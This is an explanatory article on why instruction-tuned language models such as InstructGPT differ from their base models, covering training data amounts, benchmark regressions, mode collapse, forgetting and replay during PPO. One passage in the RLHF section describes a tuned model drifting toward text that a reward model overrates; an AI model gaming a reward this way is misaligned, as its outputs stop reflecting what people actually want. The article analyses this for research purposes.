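# Why instruction-tuned models differ from their base models: the amount of feedback data or the model itself

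## How InstructGPT was made and what the question asks

InstructGPT is a family of language models that the AI company OpenAI announced in January 2022. OpenAI made it by further training GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on a small amount of human feedback until it followed written instructions instead of merely continuing them. As OpenAI wanted, people prefer InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's by a wide margin. But InstructGPT also scores lower on some standard tests, and models of its kind tend to give much the same answer every time, which OpenAI did not want. The cause of these differences is still debated. They may come from the feedback data, which was tiny compared with the text GPT-3 had learned from, or from GPT-3 itself, which may already have contained much of what the tuning seemed to add.

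### What GPT-3 does with an instruction

GPT-3 is a *base model*, meaning that OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a large body of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that this training used 300 billion tokens. The mixture of text used in this first training, or *pretraining*, is the model's *original distribution*. The training objective doesn't distinguish instructions from other text, so a base model responds to an instruction as it would to the start of any document, by producing a likely continuation.

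*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, includes a set of paired outputs from GPT-3 and InstructGPT. In one pair, the user's prompt defines the word "serendipity" and asks for a sentence that uses it. The largest GPT-3 produced three more exercises like it, each with a new, wrong definition (one was "to be happy with what you have") and a request for a sentence. The InstructGPT model of the same size restated the definition and wrote about a woman named Lori who stumbled on the right job in a new city. GPT-3's output is useless to the person who asked, but it is a reasonable continuation of the prompt, since exercises often appear several to a page.

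Users of GPT-3 learned to work with this by writing the task as an unfinished document, such as a heading for baby names followed by "1. Alfred 2. Theo 3." and a blank. A more systematic version is to put worked examples in the prompt. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls a prompt *zero-shot* when it has no such examples and *few-shot* when it has a few. Neither kind of prompt changes the model.

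### The three training steps

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it calls labelers, to write and judge responses to prompts. Some of the prompts came from the labelers and the rest from customers, who had typed them into a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. The *feedback data* consists of the labelers' written responses, their rankings of model outputs, and the prompts for both.

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), labelers wrote the responses they would want to see, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, going through the full set 16 times. The model began to overfit after one pass, meaning that its predictions of demonstrations outside the training set stopped improving, but Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred its outputs after more passes.

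Next comes the *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Labelers ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. OpenAI then broke each ranking into pairs and trained the reward model to give the better response of each pair the higher number. For a prompt $x$ with $K$ ranked responses, of which $y_w$ is the preferred and $y_l$ the rejected member of a pair, the loss is

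$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a labeler prefers $y_w$. The labelers' judgments are noisy, since they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The last step is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The tuned model writes a response to a customer's prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called *proximal policy optimization* (PPO) adjusts the tuned model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. One prompt, one response and one score make an episode. No human reads these responses, which creates a danger: the model may drift towards text that the reward model overrates. OpenAI therefore subtracted a *KL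 penalty*, a cost for moving away from the supervised model. The quantity that PPO maximizes is then roughly

$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the probability under the supervised model from which PPO started. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In this default form the penalty ties the model to the supervised model and not to GPT-3, so it offers no direct protection to anything that GPT-3 had already lost by then.

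Ouyang and colleagues trained two versions. Plain PPO is the procedure just described. PPO-ptx adds *replay*, which is continued training on samples of GPT-3's original training text. They use "InstructGPT" to mean PPO-ptx unless they state otherwise. They started PPO from a separate supervised model, not the SFT model whose scores they report. They trained this separate model with two passes over the demonstrations instead of 16, and with 10% original training text mixed in. The difference between the PPO and SFT scores therefore doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

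The amounts of data were as follows.

| Step | Training prompts | Human input for each prompt | Passes over the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 (11,295 from labelers, 1,430 from customers) | one written demonstration | 16 |
| Reward model | 33,207 (6,623 from labelers, 26,584 from customers) | a ranking of 4 to 9 outputs | 1 |
| PPO | 31,144 (all from customers) | none | about 8 (256,000 episodes) |

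The demonstrations average 38 tokens on labelers' prompts and 88 on customers' prompts. Including the validation set, they total about 620,000 tokens, or about two for every million tokens in GPT-3's pretraining.

OpenAI tuned GPT-3 at three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and used a single reward model of 6 billion parameters for all three. For the largest size, pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, SFT took 4.9 and PPO-ptx took 60. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.) Together, the two tuning runs used a little under 2% as much computation as pretraining, including the replayed text.

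### Three differences

The gap between InstructGPT and GPT-3 is really three gaps, and researchers measure each in its own way.

InstructGPT follows instructions better than GPT-3. On prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training, labelers preferred the output of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the same-sized GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt showing it how to behave, InstructGPT's share fell to 71 ± 4%. Since 50% would be a tie, the prompt alone closed about 14 points of a 35-point gap. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should draw only on the text in the prompt.

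The second gap is that the tuned model scored below GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and translation from French. Each such drop is called a *regression*. Together, the regressions make up the *alignment tax*, the capability a model loses through training meant to align it with what people want.

A base model given the same prompt many times will produce many different continuations, but tuning often makes them much less varied. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* describes this *mode collapse* as a loss of diversity and creativity that follows RLHF or instruction tuning. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a LessWrong post, defines it in measurable terms as a large rise in the model's confidence and a fall in the entropy of its outputs. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible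 outputs.

Much of the early discussion of reduced variety in model outputs goes back to Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which reported the effect in text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI offered to customers as an InstructGPT model. The post's original title blamed RLHF, which the follow-up, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, conceded was a mistake. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) had already disclosed in a footnote that the models on sale were trained with a "similar but slightly different" method. According to a comment on the follow-up, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had given the top score, and used PPO only for its successor, text-davinci-003. Many 2022 observations about "InstructGPT" therefore describe a model that was not trained with PPO.

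The InstructGPT paper has a little evidence on this point from a test for social bias, which measured how evenly each model divided its probability between two versions of a sentence. On one dataset, CrowS-Pairs, the entropy was 0.41 bits for the largest GPT-3, 0.24 after SFT, 0.33 after PPO and 0.41 after PPO-ptx. The SFT and PPO models were more certain than GPT-3, but the PPO-ptx model, which was trained with replay, was not. The test only compares two fixed sentences, though, so it may not show much about how varied a model's stories are.

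There is no reason to expect all three gaps to have the same cause. The InstructGPT paper found that adding pretraining text to the PPO step greatly reduced the benchmark regressions but barely changed labelers' preferences. If one shortage explained both the gain in preference and the benchmark losses, reducing the losses should have changed the gain too.

### New ability or easier access

On 10 February 2023, rpglover64 (2023) posted *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model* on LessWrong. The post said that GPT-3 predicts tokens, whereas InstructGPT follows instructions, which is a new capability built on the old knowledge. It asked how that capability develops and sketched some experiments.

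Another user, Jozdien, denied the premise, arguing that the base model can already follow instructions if one phrases the request as a question and leaves a space for the answer. In Jozdien's view, tuning makes the answer concise and stops the model before it invents the next question. Good enough prompting should come close to the same result, particularly with *soft prompts*, which are strings of numbers that an optimizer finds and feeds to the model in place of words. rpglover64 granted much of this but held that a large change in output for identical input is a real difference, however simple the change inside the model. Jozdien finally described tuning as shifting and narrowing the model's distribution, so that text in which someone complies with an instruction becomes likely without any hint in the prompt.

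Neither of them had measurements. The 71% figure is relevant to the dispute because it shows that a handmade prompt did not bring GPT-3 level with InstructGPT. But it is a weak test of what the best possible prompt could do, because Ouyang and colleagues found their prompt through a contest in which two of them spent an hour each.

### The candidate causes

"Too little data" can mean at least four things, and they do not move together.

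The amount of feedback data may mean the number of unique prompts. The count of 12,725 for SFT overstates the dataset's variety, because many of the prompts share an instruction with others. A labeler would write one instruction with several question-and-answer pairs, and OpenAI made each pair a training example with the other pairs as context. The amount may instead mean the number of labels. A ranking of four outputs contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,207 rankings yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before ties are removed. But comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass.

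The amount of data is also distinct from how often it is repeated and what it covers. Sixteen passes over a small set may do harm that one pass over a set 16 times as large would not. In the reward-model data, 45.6% of customers' prompts asked for free composition and only 2.6% for answers from a supplied text, and more than 96% of the whole dataset was in English. Ten times as many prompts in the same proportions would leave the less common tasks and languages with the same small shares of the data.

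A *model-side effect* is caused by something in the model before tuning, such as its parameter count, its pretraining, or its latent ability, meaning what it can already do but seldom does without the right prompt. The InstructGPT experiments can provide evidence about parameter count, because OpenAI tuned models of three sizes. They provide almost no evidence about pretraining, because all the GPT-3 models in Brown and colleagues' table, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, trained on the same 300 billion tokens, and Ouyang and colleagues never started from a base model that was pretrained differently.

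A critic can blame the small amount of feedback data for the losses, while OpenAI used it to explain the gains. OpenAI reasoned that tuning with less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining can teach a model little that is new, so it must mostly "unlock" what GPT-3 had already learned. One commenter under the forum post *New GPT3 Impressive Capabilities* passed on a belief that even a few hundred examples could have produced much of the improvement, but gave no evidence for it. OpenAI's inference is plausible for the gains, but it doesn't apply to the losses, because training that is too brief to teach a model much may still be long enough to disturb what it has already learned.

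A third possible cause is that tuning leaves out the original pretraining data. Plain PPO does not reward the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well, so that skill may decay during tuning. If so, more feedback of the same kind would not fix the problem.

The fourth is the training objective. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the distribution of text that people write, while PPO rewards it for producing responses that score highly. A model that always gives the one best-scoring response does well under PPO but badly under pretraining, so PPO could narrow the outputs even with unlimited feedback and a perfect reward model.

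*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an early reaction to the paper, listed separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the human preference data as one of the directions worth pursuing. OpenAI changed both at once when it moved from SFT to PPO. That step introduced a new objective along with 33,000 rankings and 31,000 customer prompts, whereas the earlier demonstrations had come almost entirely from prompts that labelers wrote.

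## How large the losses are and at which stage they appear

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* includes a table near its end with benchmark scores for every model at every size. The paper names four benchmarks on which plain PPO, the version without replay, did worse than GPT-3. In SQuADv2, the model must answer a question from a given paragraph or reply that the answer isn't there. DROP questions require counting or comparison, such as finding which age group in a town was the second largest. The third benchmark involves translating 1,500 French sentences into English. In HellaSwag, the model must choose which of four sentences best continues a short text.

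The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models. SQuADv2 and DROP use F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the expected answer. Translation uses BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Few-shot prompts contain four extra passages with their questions for SQuADv2 and DROP, and 15 worked examples for the other two tests. Tuning improved the score in the last row, RTE, which is a test of whether a passage supports a given conclusion.

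| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 |
| | few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 |
| DROP (F1) | zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 |
| | few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 |
| French to English (BLEU) | zero-shot | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 |
| | few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
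| | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| RTE (% correct) | zero-shot | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 |
| | few-shot | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 |

With few-shot prompts, the PPO model scored 17.80 points lower than GPT-3 on SQuADv2, a drop of about a quarter, and 13.35 points lower on translation, a drop of a third. On HellaSwag it scored only about 3 points lower. The SFT model lost much less on SQuADv2 and translation, and it slightly beat GPT-3 on few-shot DROP.

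The gains on RTE look large, but the test has only 277 questions, and the 6B model's few-shot score fell from 68.2% to 58.5%. Some other gains depend on the prompt. On SST, which involves classifying snippets of text as positive or negative, PPO raised the 6B model's zero-shot score from 61.6% to 82.0% but lowered its few-shot score from 93.0% to 88.0%. GPT-3 could evidently do the task once it had seen some examples, so the zero-shot gain probably comes from understanding the prompt better.

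### Written answers and multiple choice

The largest model's losses depend heavily on how it has to answer. It writes a short answer or a translation on five of the tests in the table: DROP, SQuADv2, translation, QuAC (dialogue about a text) and WSC (what pronouns refer to). With few-shot prompts, PPO's losses on these tests range from 7.5 points on DROP to 17.8 on SQuADv2. On HellaSwag, RTE and SST, the evaluators instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to fixed options. There, PPO's score falls by 3.2 points on HellaSwag, rises by 9.7 on RTE and does not change on SST. These figures leave out summarization, for which the paper prints identical numbers for two different datasets.

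Part of the loss on written answers could therefore come from a change of style. Suppose the expected answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "The answer is 25 to 44". The answer is right, but by a plain word count it contains all three expected words plus three extra ones, so its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. The evaluators also cut every output off at the first line break, so a model that opens with an introductory line could lose its answer.

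But style is unlikely to explain all of the losses. A few-shot prompt shows the model how short the answers should be, yet it only reduces the SQuADv2 loss from 20.6 points to 17.8. Examples help more on DROP, where the SFT model scored 11.7 points below GPT-3 without them and 0.6 above it with them. On that test, the SFT model had kept the skill but failed to show it without examples.

### Loss by model size

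The next table shows how many few-shot points each tuned model lost relative to the GPT-3 model of the same size. A minus sign means the tuned model scored higher.

| Benchmark | Tuning | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | PPO | 10.75 | 9.99 | 17.80 |
| | SFT | 12.24 | 8.42 | 3.85 |
| DROP | PPO | 3.82 | 2.97 | 7.49 |
| | SFT | 1.59 | −0.91 | −0.58 |
| French to English | PPO | 9.72 | 5.53 | 13.35 |
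| | SFT | 6.64 | 3.73 | 4.86 |

Under PPO, the largest model lost the most on all three tests. Its scores had further to fall because they started higher, but it also lost the largest share of its starting score. On SQuADv2, it lost 26%, compared with 18% for the smallest model and 16% for the middle one. On translation, the difference in shares is slight (33% for the largest and 31% for the smallest). The 175B PPO model scored lower than the 6B PPO model on both SQuADv2 and translation.

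Size alone does not explain why the largest model lost most under PPO, because the same GPT-3 models showed a different pattern under SFT. On SQuADv2, the SFT loss shrank from 12 points to 4 as the model grew, and on DROP, only the smallest SFT model lost anything.

The PPO rows don't show a steady trend either, since the 6B model lost least on every test. All three models shared a 6B reward model, which is larger than the smallest model, the same size as the middle one and about 1/29 the size of the largest. The comparison therefore changes both the size of the model and its size relative to the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that 6B reward models led to equally strong PPO models, but they give no benchmark scores for that comparison.

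They also trained the model sizes with different settings. For SFT, the largest model had about half the learning rate of the other two and took four times as many steps, because its batches held 8 examples instead of 32. For PPO, they searched a tenfold range of learning rates at the two smaller sizes but were able to try only two values at 175B. They kept the models that people rated highest, so the chosen settings may not be the best ones for benchmarks.

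Each number in the table comes from one trained model. SQuADv2 and DROP have about 12,000 and 9,500 questions, so the choice of questions adds little error. But we don't know how much the scores would change if OpenAI repeated the training. With only three model sizes, one unlucky run at 175B could produce the whole pattern.

### Why the columns are not successive stages

In the first table, the supervised model scores about 4 points below the base model on few-shot SQuADv2, and the PPO model scores about 14 points lower still. The second gap doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because PPO started from a different supervised model, which is not in the table. That model had only two passes over the demonstrations, with some pretraining text mixed in, and Ouyang and colleagues chose its learning rate partly for low loss on pretraining text.

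Ouyang and colleagues also trained the 1.3B model for 512,000 episodes instead of 256,000, with replay and three random seeds. On DROP and SQuADv2, the model started above GPT-3 and declined during training to slightly below it. If its early scores are close to those of the starting model, the supervised training that led to the 1.3B PPO models had not lowered scores on these two tests. The 16-pass SFT model of the same size, by contrast, lost 12 points on few-shot SQuADv2. Plain PPO's loss of nearly 11 points at that size would then have arisen entirely during reinforcement learning.

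So losses can appear at either stage. They appeared after a long supervised run without original text, and also after PPO that apparently started from an undamaged model. This evidence covers only the smallest model size. It also doesn't show whether the lighter supervised run was harmless because it was shorter or because it included original text, since OpenAI changed both.

The longer run, which used the same human feedback for twice as many episodes, is the paper's closest test of how data size affects regressions. No experiment varied the amount of human feedback and then measured benchmark performance. Ouyang and colleagues varied the weight on replayed text, the strength of the KL penalty, the learning rate, the batch size and the make-up of the starting model. They trained some reward models on rankings from four of five labeler groups, but only to test how well the models predicted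 the fifth group's preferences. They left the effect of more unique prompts to future work. The results therefore don't show whether ten times as much feedback would have made the losses smaller, larger or no different.

### GPT-4's exam scores

A year later, *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included a similar comparison for a much stronger model. OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams to the GPT-4 base model and to GPT-4 after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%, so OpenAI concluded that the tuning had not substantially changed the base model's capability.

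Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. GPT-4's score rose from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, and from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad paper. It fell from 90.9% to 84.1% on SAT writing and from 72.5% to 66.2% on AP Art History. But these exams are short. If the GRE and chemistry tests had 40 and 60 questions, as the percentages suggest, the gains amount to four and seven more correct answers.

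The even average is weaker evidence against an alignment tax than it may seem, because it covers only multiple-choice questions, on which InstructGPT had lost little. OpenAI did not compare the models on free-response questions, where the earlier losses were largest, because its method of sampling those answers probably favors a model that follows instructions.

### Counting the questions lost and gained

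An unchanged average can also hide large losses, because the tuned model may fail many questions that the base model got right and make up for them on others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted both kinds of change in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They call a question *forgotten* if the model answered it correctly before tuning and wrongly afterwards, and they call the opposite change *backward transfer*.

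On multiple-choice questions, some of these changes are just luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. There is then one lucky guess for every $k-1$ unlucky ones, so a model with accuracy $a$ gets a share $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of all questions right by luck. The forgetting to expect from chance alone is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

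and they subtract it from the observed share. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, for example, chance accounts for $(0.2/3)\times 0.3$, or 2% of the questions. They correct the gains in the same way.

The analysis covers 12 benchmarks and several model families with public weights, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The table shows the corrected shares of questions lost and gained through instruction tuning, overall and in two of the categories.

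| Model | All: lost | All: gained | Math: lost | Math: gained | Culture: lost | Culture: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.5% | 10.5% | 7.7% | 18.9% | 11.7% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 11.0% | 4.2% | 19.0% | 16.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.0% | 8.9% | 6.2% | 17.8% | 14.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7% | 8.2% | 4.5% | 15.9% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8% | 11.4% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 25.3% | 3.9% |

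Every tuned model in the table scores slightly higher than its base. But each also lost between 7% and 11% of all the test questions, meaning that the base answered them correctly and the tuned model did not. Comparing Llama's average scores would show a difference of less than one point. The gains are largest in math. The losses in culture are large, but that category has only two sets of questions, one about sports and one about film recommendations, so they may be weak evidence about cultural knowledge in general.

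Some of these losses and gains are noise that the correction doesn't remove. The models sampled their answers randomly, so a model that gets a question right seven times in ten can change its result without any training. The results for INTELLECT-2, another model in the study, give a rough idea of the size of this effect. This 32B model started from an already tuned model, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that its further training changed almost nothing. It lost 1.3% of questions and gained 1.4%. Base models may answer less consistently, but the noise would have to be several times larger to account for losses of 7% to 11%.

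Forgetting in this sense also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost knowledge. The base models received worked examples to teach them the answer format, while the tuned models received only an instruction. Harmon and colleagues found that the results can change greatly with the prompt, particularly for models with narrow training. For instance, some models trained on code put their answers inside a program, where the scoring software had trouble finding them.

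Larger Qwen2.5 models forgot less, from 8.5% at 3B to 6.7% at 32B, which is the reverse of InstructGPT's pattern under PPO. The two results don't contradict each other, since the tuning, tests and prompts all differ, but they make it hard to defend a general rule that larger models lose more.

Training a base model for long step-by-step reasoning shifts the balance further towards gains. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on the Qwen2.5 32B base, lost 1.5% of math questions and gained 22.5%, though it still lost 15.7% in the culture category. The clear exception among the reasoning models trained from a base is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which lost 21.4% of all questions and gained 6.7%. Harmon and colleagues read its outputs and found that it often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

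### Base and tuned models in 2025 and 2026

On a single attempt at a well-defined task, a current tuned model usually matches or beats its base model. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests models' knowledge of real-world statistical distributions, compared six base models, including Llama 3 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, with their tuned versions. Overall, the tuned version did as well or better in every pair, though it did worse on some individual tasks in the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 pairs.

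The evidence on mathematics is more mixed than the gains in Harmon and colleagues' table suggest. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) tested models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning but gives no examples. The base models consistently scored higher, by as much as 32.67% for Llama3-70B. When the prompt included worked examples, the tuned models caught up or moved ahead. Munjal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns instead of reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the tuned models could still do the arithmetic, but the prompt without examples did not elicit it. That would not explain why base models also did better on MedCalc, a medical test.

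Base models are more consistently ahead at predicting what people do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that the base model outperformed its tuned version in almost every direct comparison. The average effect sizes were small, at 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But the gap grew from one generation of Qwen models to the next, because the base models improved while tuning worsened their predictions more. Predicting people less well is a loss by the standard of the pretraining objective, but a user who wants correct answers may never notice it.

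The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, compared 14 base models with their tuned versions on tasks that require several rounds of tool use, such as finding a product in a simulated web shop. They ran each task up to 128 times and calculated *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If $c$ of $n$ recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate for a task is

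$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The tuned models were well ahead with one attempt ($k=1$), but the base models gained more from extra attempts and in most cases overtook them. On the web-shop tasks, the base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B solved more than 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, and the tuned version solved 56%. The tuned model was far more reliable on the tasks it could do. It solved 26% of them on every attempt, whereas the base model solved none every time.

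The base and tuned models ran under different conditions. Oh and colleagues gave the base models a simple system prompt and less strict software for reading their tool calls. On one benchmark, this help raised the average pass@32 of eight base models from 15% to 49%. The tuned models used each benchmark's standard setup, because the extra help made them worse, and ran with their step-by-step thinking mode off. The comparison therefore shows that the base models can reach many of these solutions with some help, but it may understate what the tuned models can do with thinking mode on.

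The loss also depends on model size. In the web shop, the 4B Gemma base model had not overtaken its tuned version after 128 attempts, while the 31B base model overtook its own after about three. By this measure, the larger model lost more through tuning, as did the largest InstructGPT model under PPO. Larger Qwen2.5 models, however, forgot fewer questions.

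## The case that the original training data is missing

Pretraining maintains many skills at once because its text is so varied. One batch might contain a news story, a page of French and a quiz with its answers, and an update that made GPT-3 worse at predicting any of them would raise the loss. Plain PPO lacks this check because its updates depend on how the reward model scores responses to customers' prompts, few of which ask the model to answer a question from a given paragraph. But those updates change the same parameters that the model uses for reading comprehension and translation. The result is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on a new task damages a network's performance on an old one.

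On this view, the regressions occur because tuning leaves out GPT-3's original training text, not because of too little feedback or a weakness in GPT-3. Mixing some of that text back into the tuning should prevent them. OpenAI built PPO-ptx to try this.

### The PPO-ptx objective

PPO-ptx maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

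The expression in large brackets is plain PPO's objective, the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, with $\beta$ set to 0.02. The last term is the pretraining objective, weighted by $\gamma$. The passage $z$ is drawn at random from GPT-3's training text, and $\log\pi(z)$ rises as the model gets better at predicting it. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives plain PPO.

OpenAI used a $\gamma$ of 27.8 at all three model sizes. The terms for the original text and the reward are in different units, so this doesn't mean that the original text counted 28 times as much as the reward.

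For every 64 responses, the training software computed the PPO gradient, then the gradient on 512 passages from the original training data, multiplied the second gradient by $\gamma$, and added the two. That is eight passages per response, or about 2 million over the whole run. If each passage filled the model's context window of about 2,000 tokens, the total was about 4 billion tokens. This is 1.4% of what GPT-3 trained on, but more than 6,000 times the length of all the labelers' demonstrations.

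The reported compute supports this estimate. Training the largest model on 4 billion tokens would take about 50 petaflop/s-days, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, and OpenAI reported 60 for all of PPO-ptx. So most of the computation in this feedback stage was probably further pretraining.

### How much of the loss replay prevented

Both versions of PPO started from the same supervised model and were trained separately, so PPO-ptx avoided part of plain PPO's loss during tuning rather than recovering from it afterwards. The share of the loss avoided is PPO-ptx's lead over plain PPO divided by GPT-3's lead over plain PPO. These are the results at 175 billion parameters.

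| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| | zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| DROP (F1) | few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| | zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
| French to English (BLEU) | few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| | zero-shot | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |

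On few-shot HellaSwag, PPO-ptx scored 82.0% and GPT-3 scored 79.1%. Preventing damage can't by itself raise a model above its starting point, so the feedback or the extra 4 billion tokens of pretraining may have helped. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* doesn't include a control that would show which, such as GPT-3 trained on the same extra passages without feedback.

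The smaller models show a sharper split between the two kinds of prompt.

| Benchmark | Prompt | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 95% | 115% | 101% |
| | zero-shot | 1% | −2% | 78% |
| DROP | few-shot | 60% | 77% | 74% |
| | zero-shot | 0% | −22% | 15% |
| French to English | few-shot | 62% | 65% | 76% |
| | zero-shot | 55% | 53% | 69% |

Replay prevented most of the loss at every model size when the prompt included worked examples. Without them, it did not reduce the loss for the two smaller models on SQuADv2 and DROP.

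PPO-ptx's zero-shot DROP score probably dropped because a zero-shot prompt looks like a customer's request. The prompt opens with an instruction to answer using the passage, and OpenAI had trained the model to answer instructions in a new way, which may lower a word-overlap score. Replay preserves the model's behavior on ordinary documents but has less influence on how it responds to requests, because the reward governs those responses. Worked examples make the prompt look like a document again. The supervised model's zero-shot DROP score of 15.79 fits this account. It was close to PPO-ptx's 15.23, so imitating the demonstrations was enough to produce a drop of that size.

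The test for social bias supports the same conclusion. On CrowS-Pairs sentences alone, replay brought the largest model's entropy back to GPT-3's level. But when the prompt also included an instruction to complete the sentence politely and without bias, the entropy was 0.36 bits for GPT-3, 0.27 for PPO and 0.24 for PPO-ptx, so replay did not restore any of the lost entropy.

Translation fits less well. Its prompt also opens with an instruction, yet replay prevented more than half of the zero-shot loss at every size. The largest model still scored 3.2 BLEU points below GPT-3 with 15 worked examples in its prompt, which should have made the format clear. Perhaps a random sample of the original text contains too little French to fully preserve the skill. Labelers may also have preferred freer wording, which would lower BLEU without making the translations worse. OpenAI didn't test either idea.

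### Weight, penalty, amount and length

Ouyang and colleagues used the 1.3B model to test which features of the method mattered. They varied $\gamma$ and measured the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP. Values of 20 or more removed the regressions on both.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also tests a simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty with no original training text. This might work if the model loses skills because it drifts too far. The experiment set $\gamma$ to zero, measured drift from GPT-3 instead of from the supervised model, and raised $\beta$ step by step to 2.0, 100 times the default. The benchmark scores never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply.

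This is the best evidence in the InstructGPT experiments for the missing-data view, because it suggests that limiting how much the model changes overall is not enough. The KL penalty compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts, so a model could stay close to GPT-3 there and still get worse at reading a paragraph about census figures. Replay trains the model directly on the original text. However, the KL penalty also gives a noisier training signal, because it works through the scores of sampled responses, while replay trains on each token of a passage. That difference could explain some of the penalty's failure.

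The amount of original text mattered as well as its weight, $\gamma$. With four passages per episode instead of eight, and $\gamma$ unchanged, the model's loss on original text often rose throughout training, so by that measure the model was still forgetting. Using 32 passages per episode gave better human ratings in preliminary runs but took several times as long. Eight was a compromise, and it still took twice as long to train as plain PPO.

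Replay also seems to slow forgetting without stopping it. The 512,000-episode run used replay throughout, but the model's DROP and SQuADv2 scores still fell below GPT-3's. By the end of that run, the model had gone through the customers' prompts about 16 times.

### What the comparison proves

PPO and PPO-ptx used the same base model, reward model, customer prompts and human labels. Most of the few-shot loss disappeared when OpenAI added text from the original training data to PPO-ptx's training. Preventing most of the loss therefore required neither a bigger model nor more feedback. Even the 1.3B model could learn the new behavior and keep nearly all of its few-shot skill on SQuADv2.

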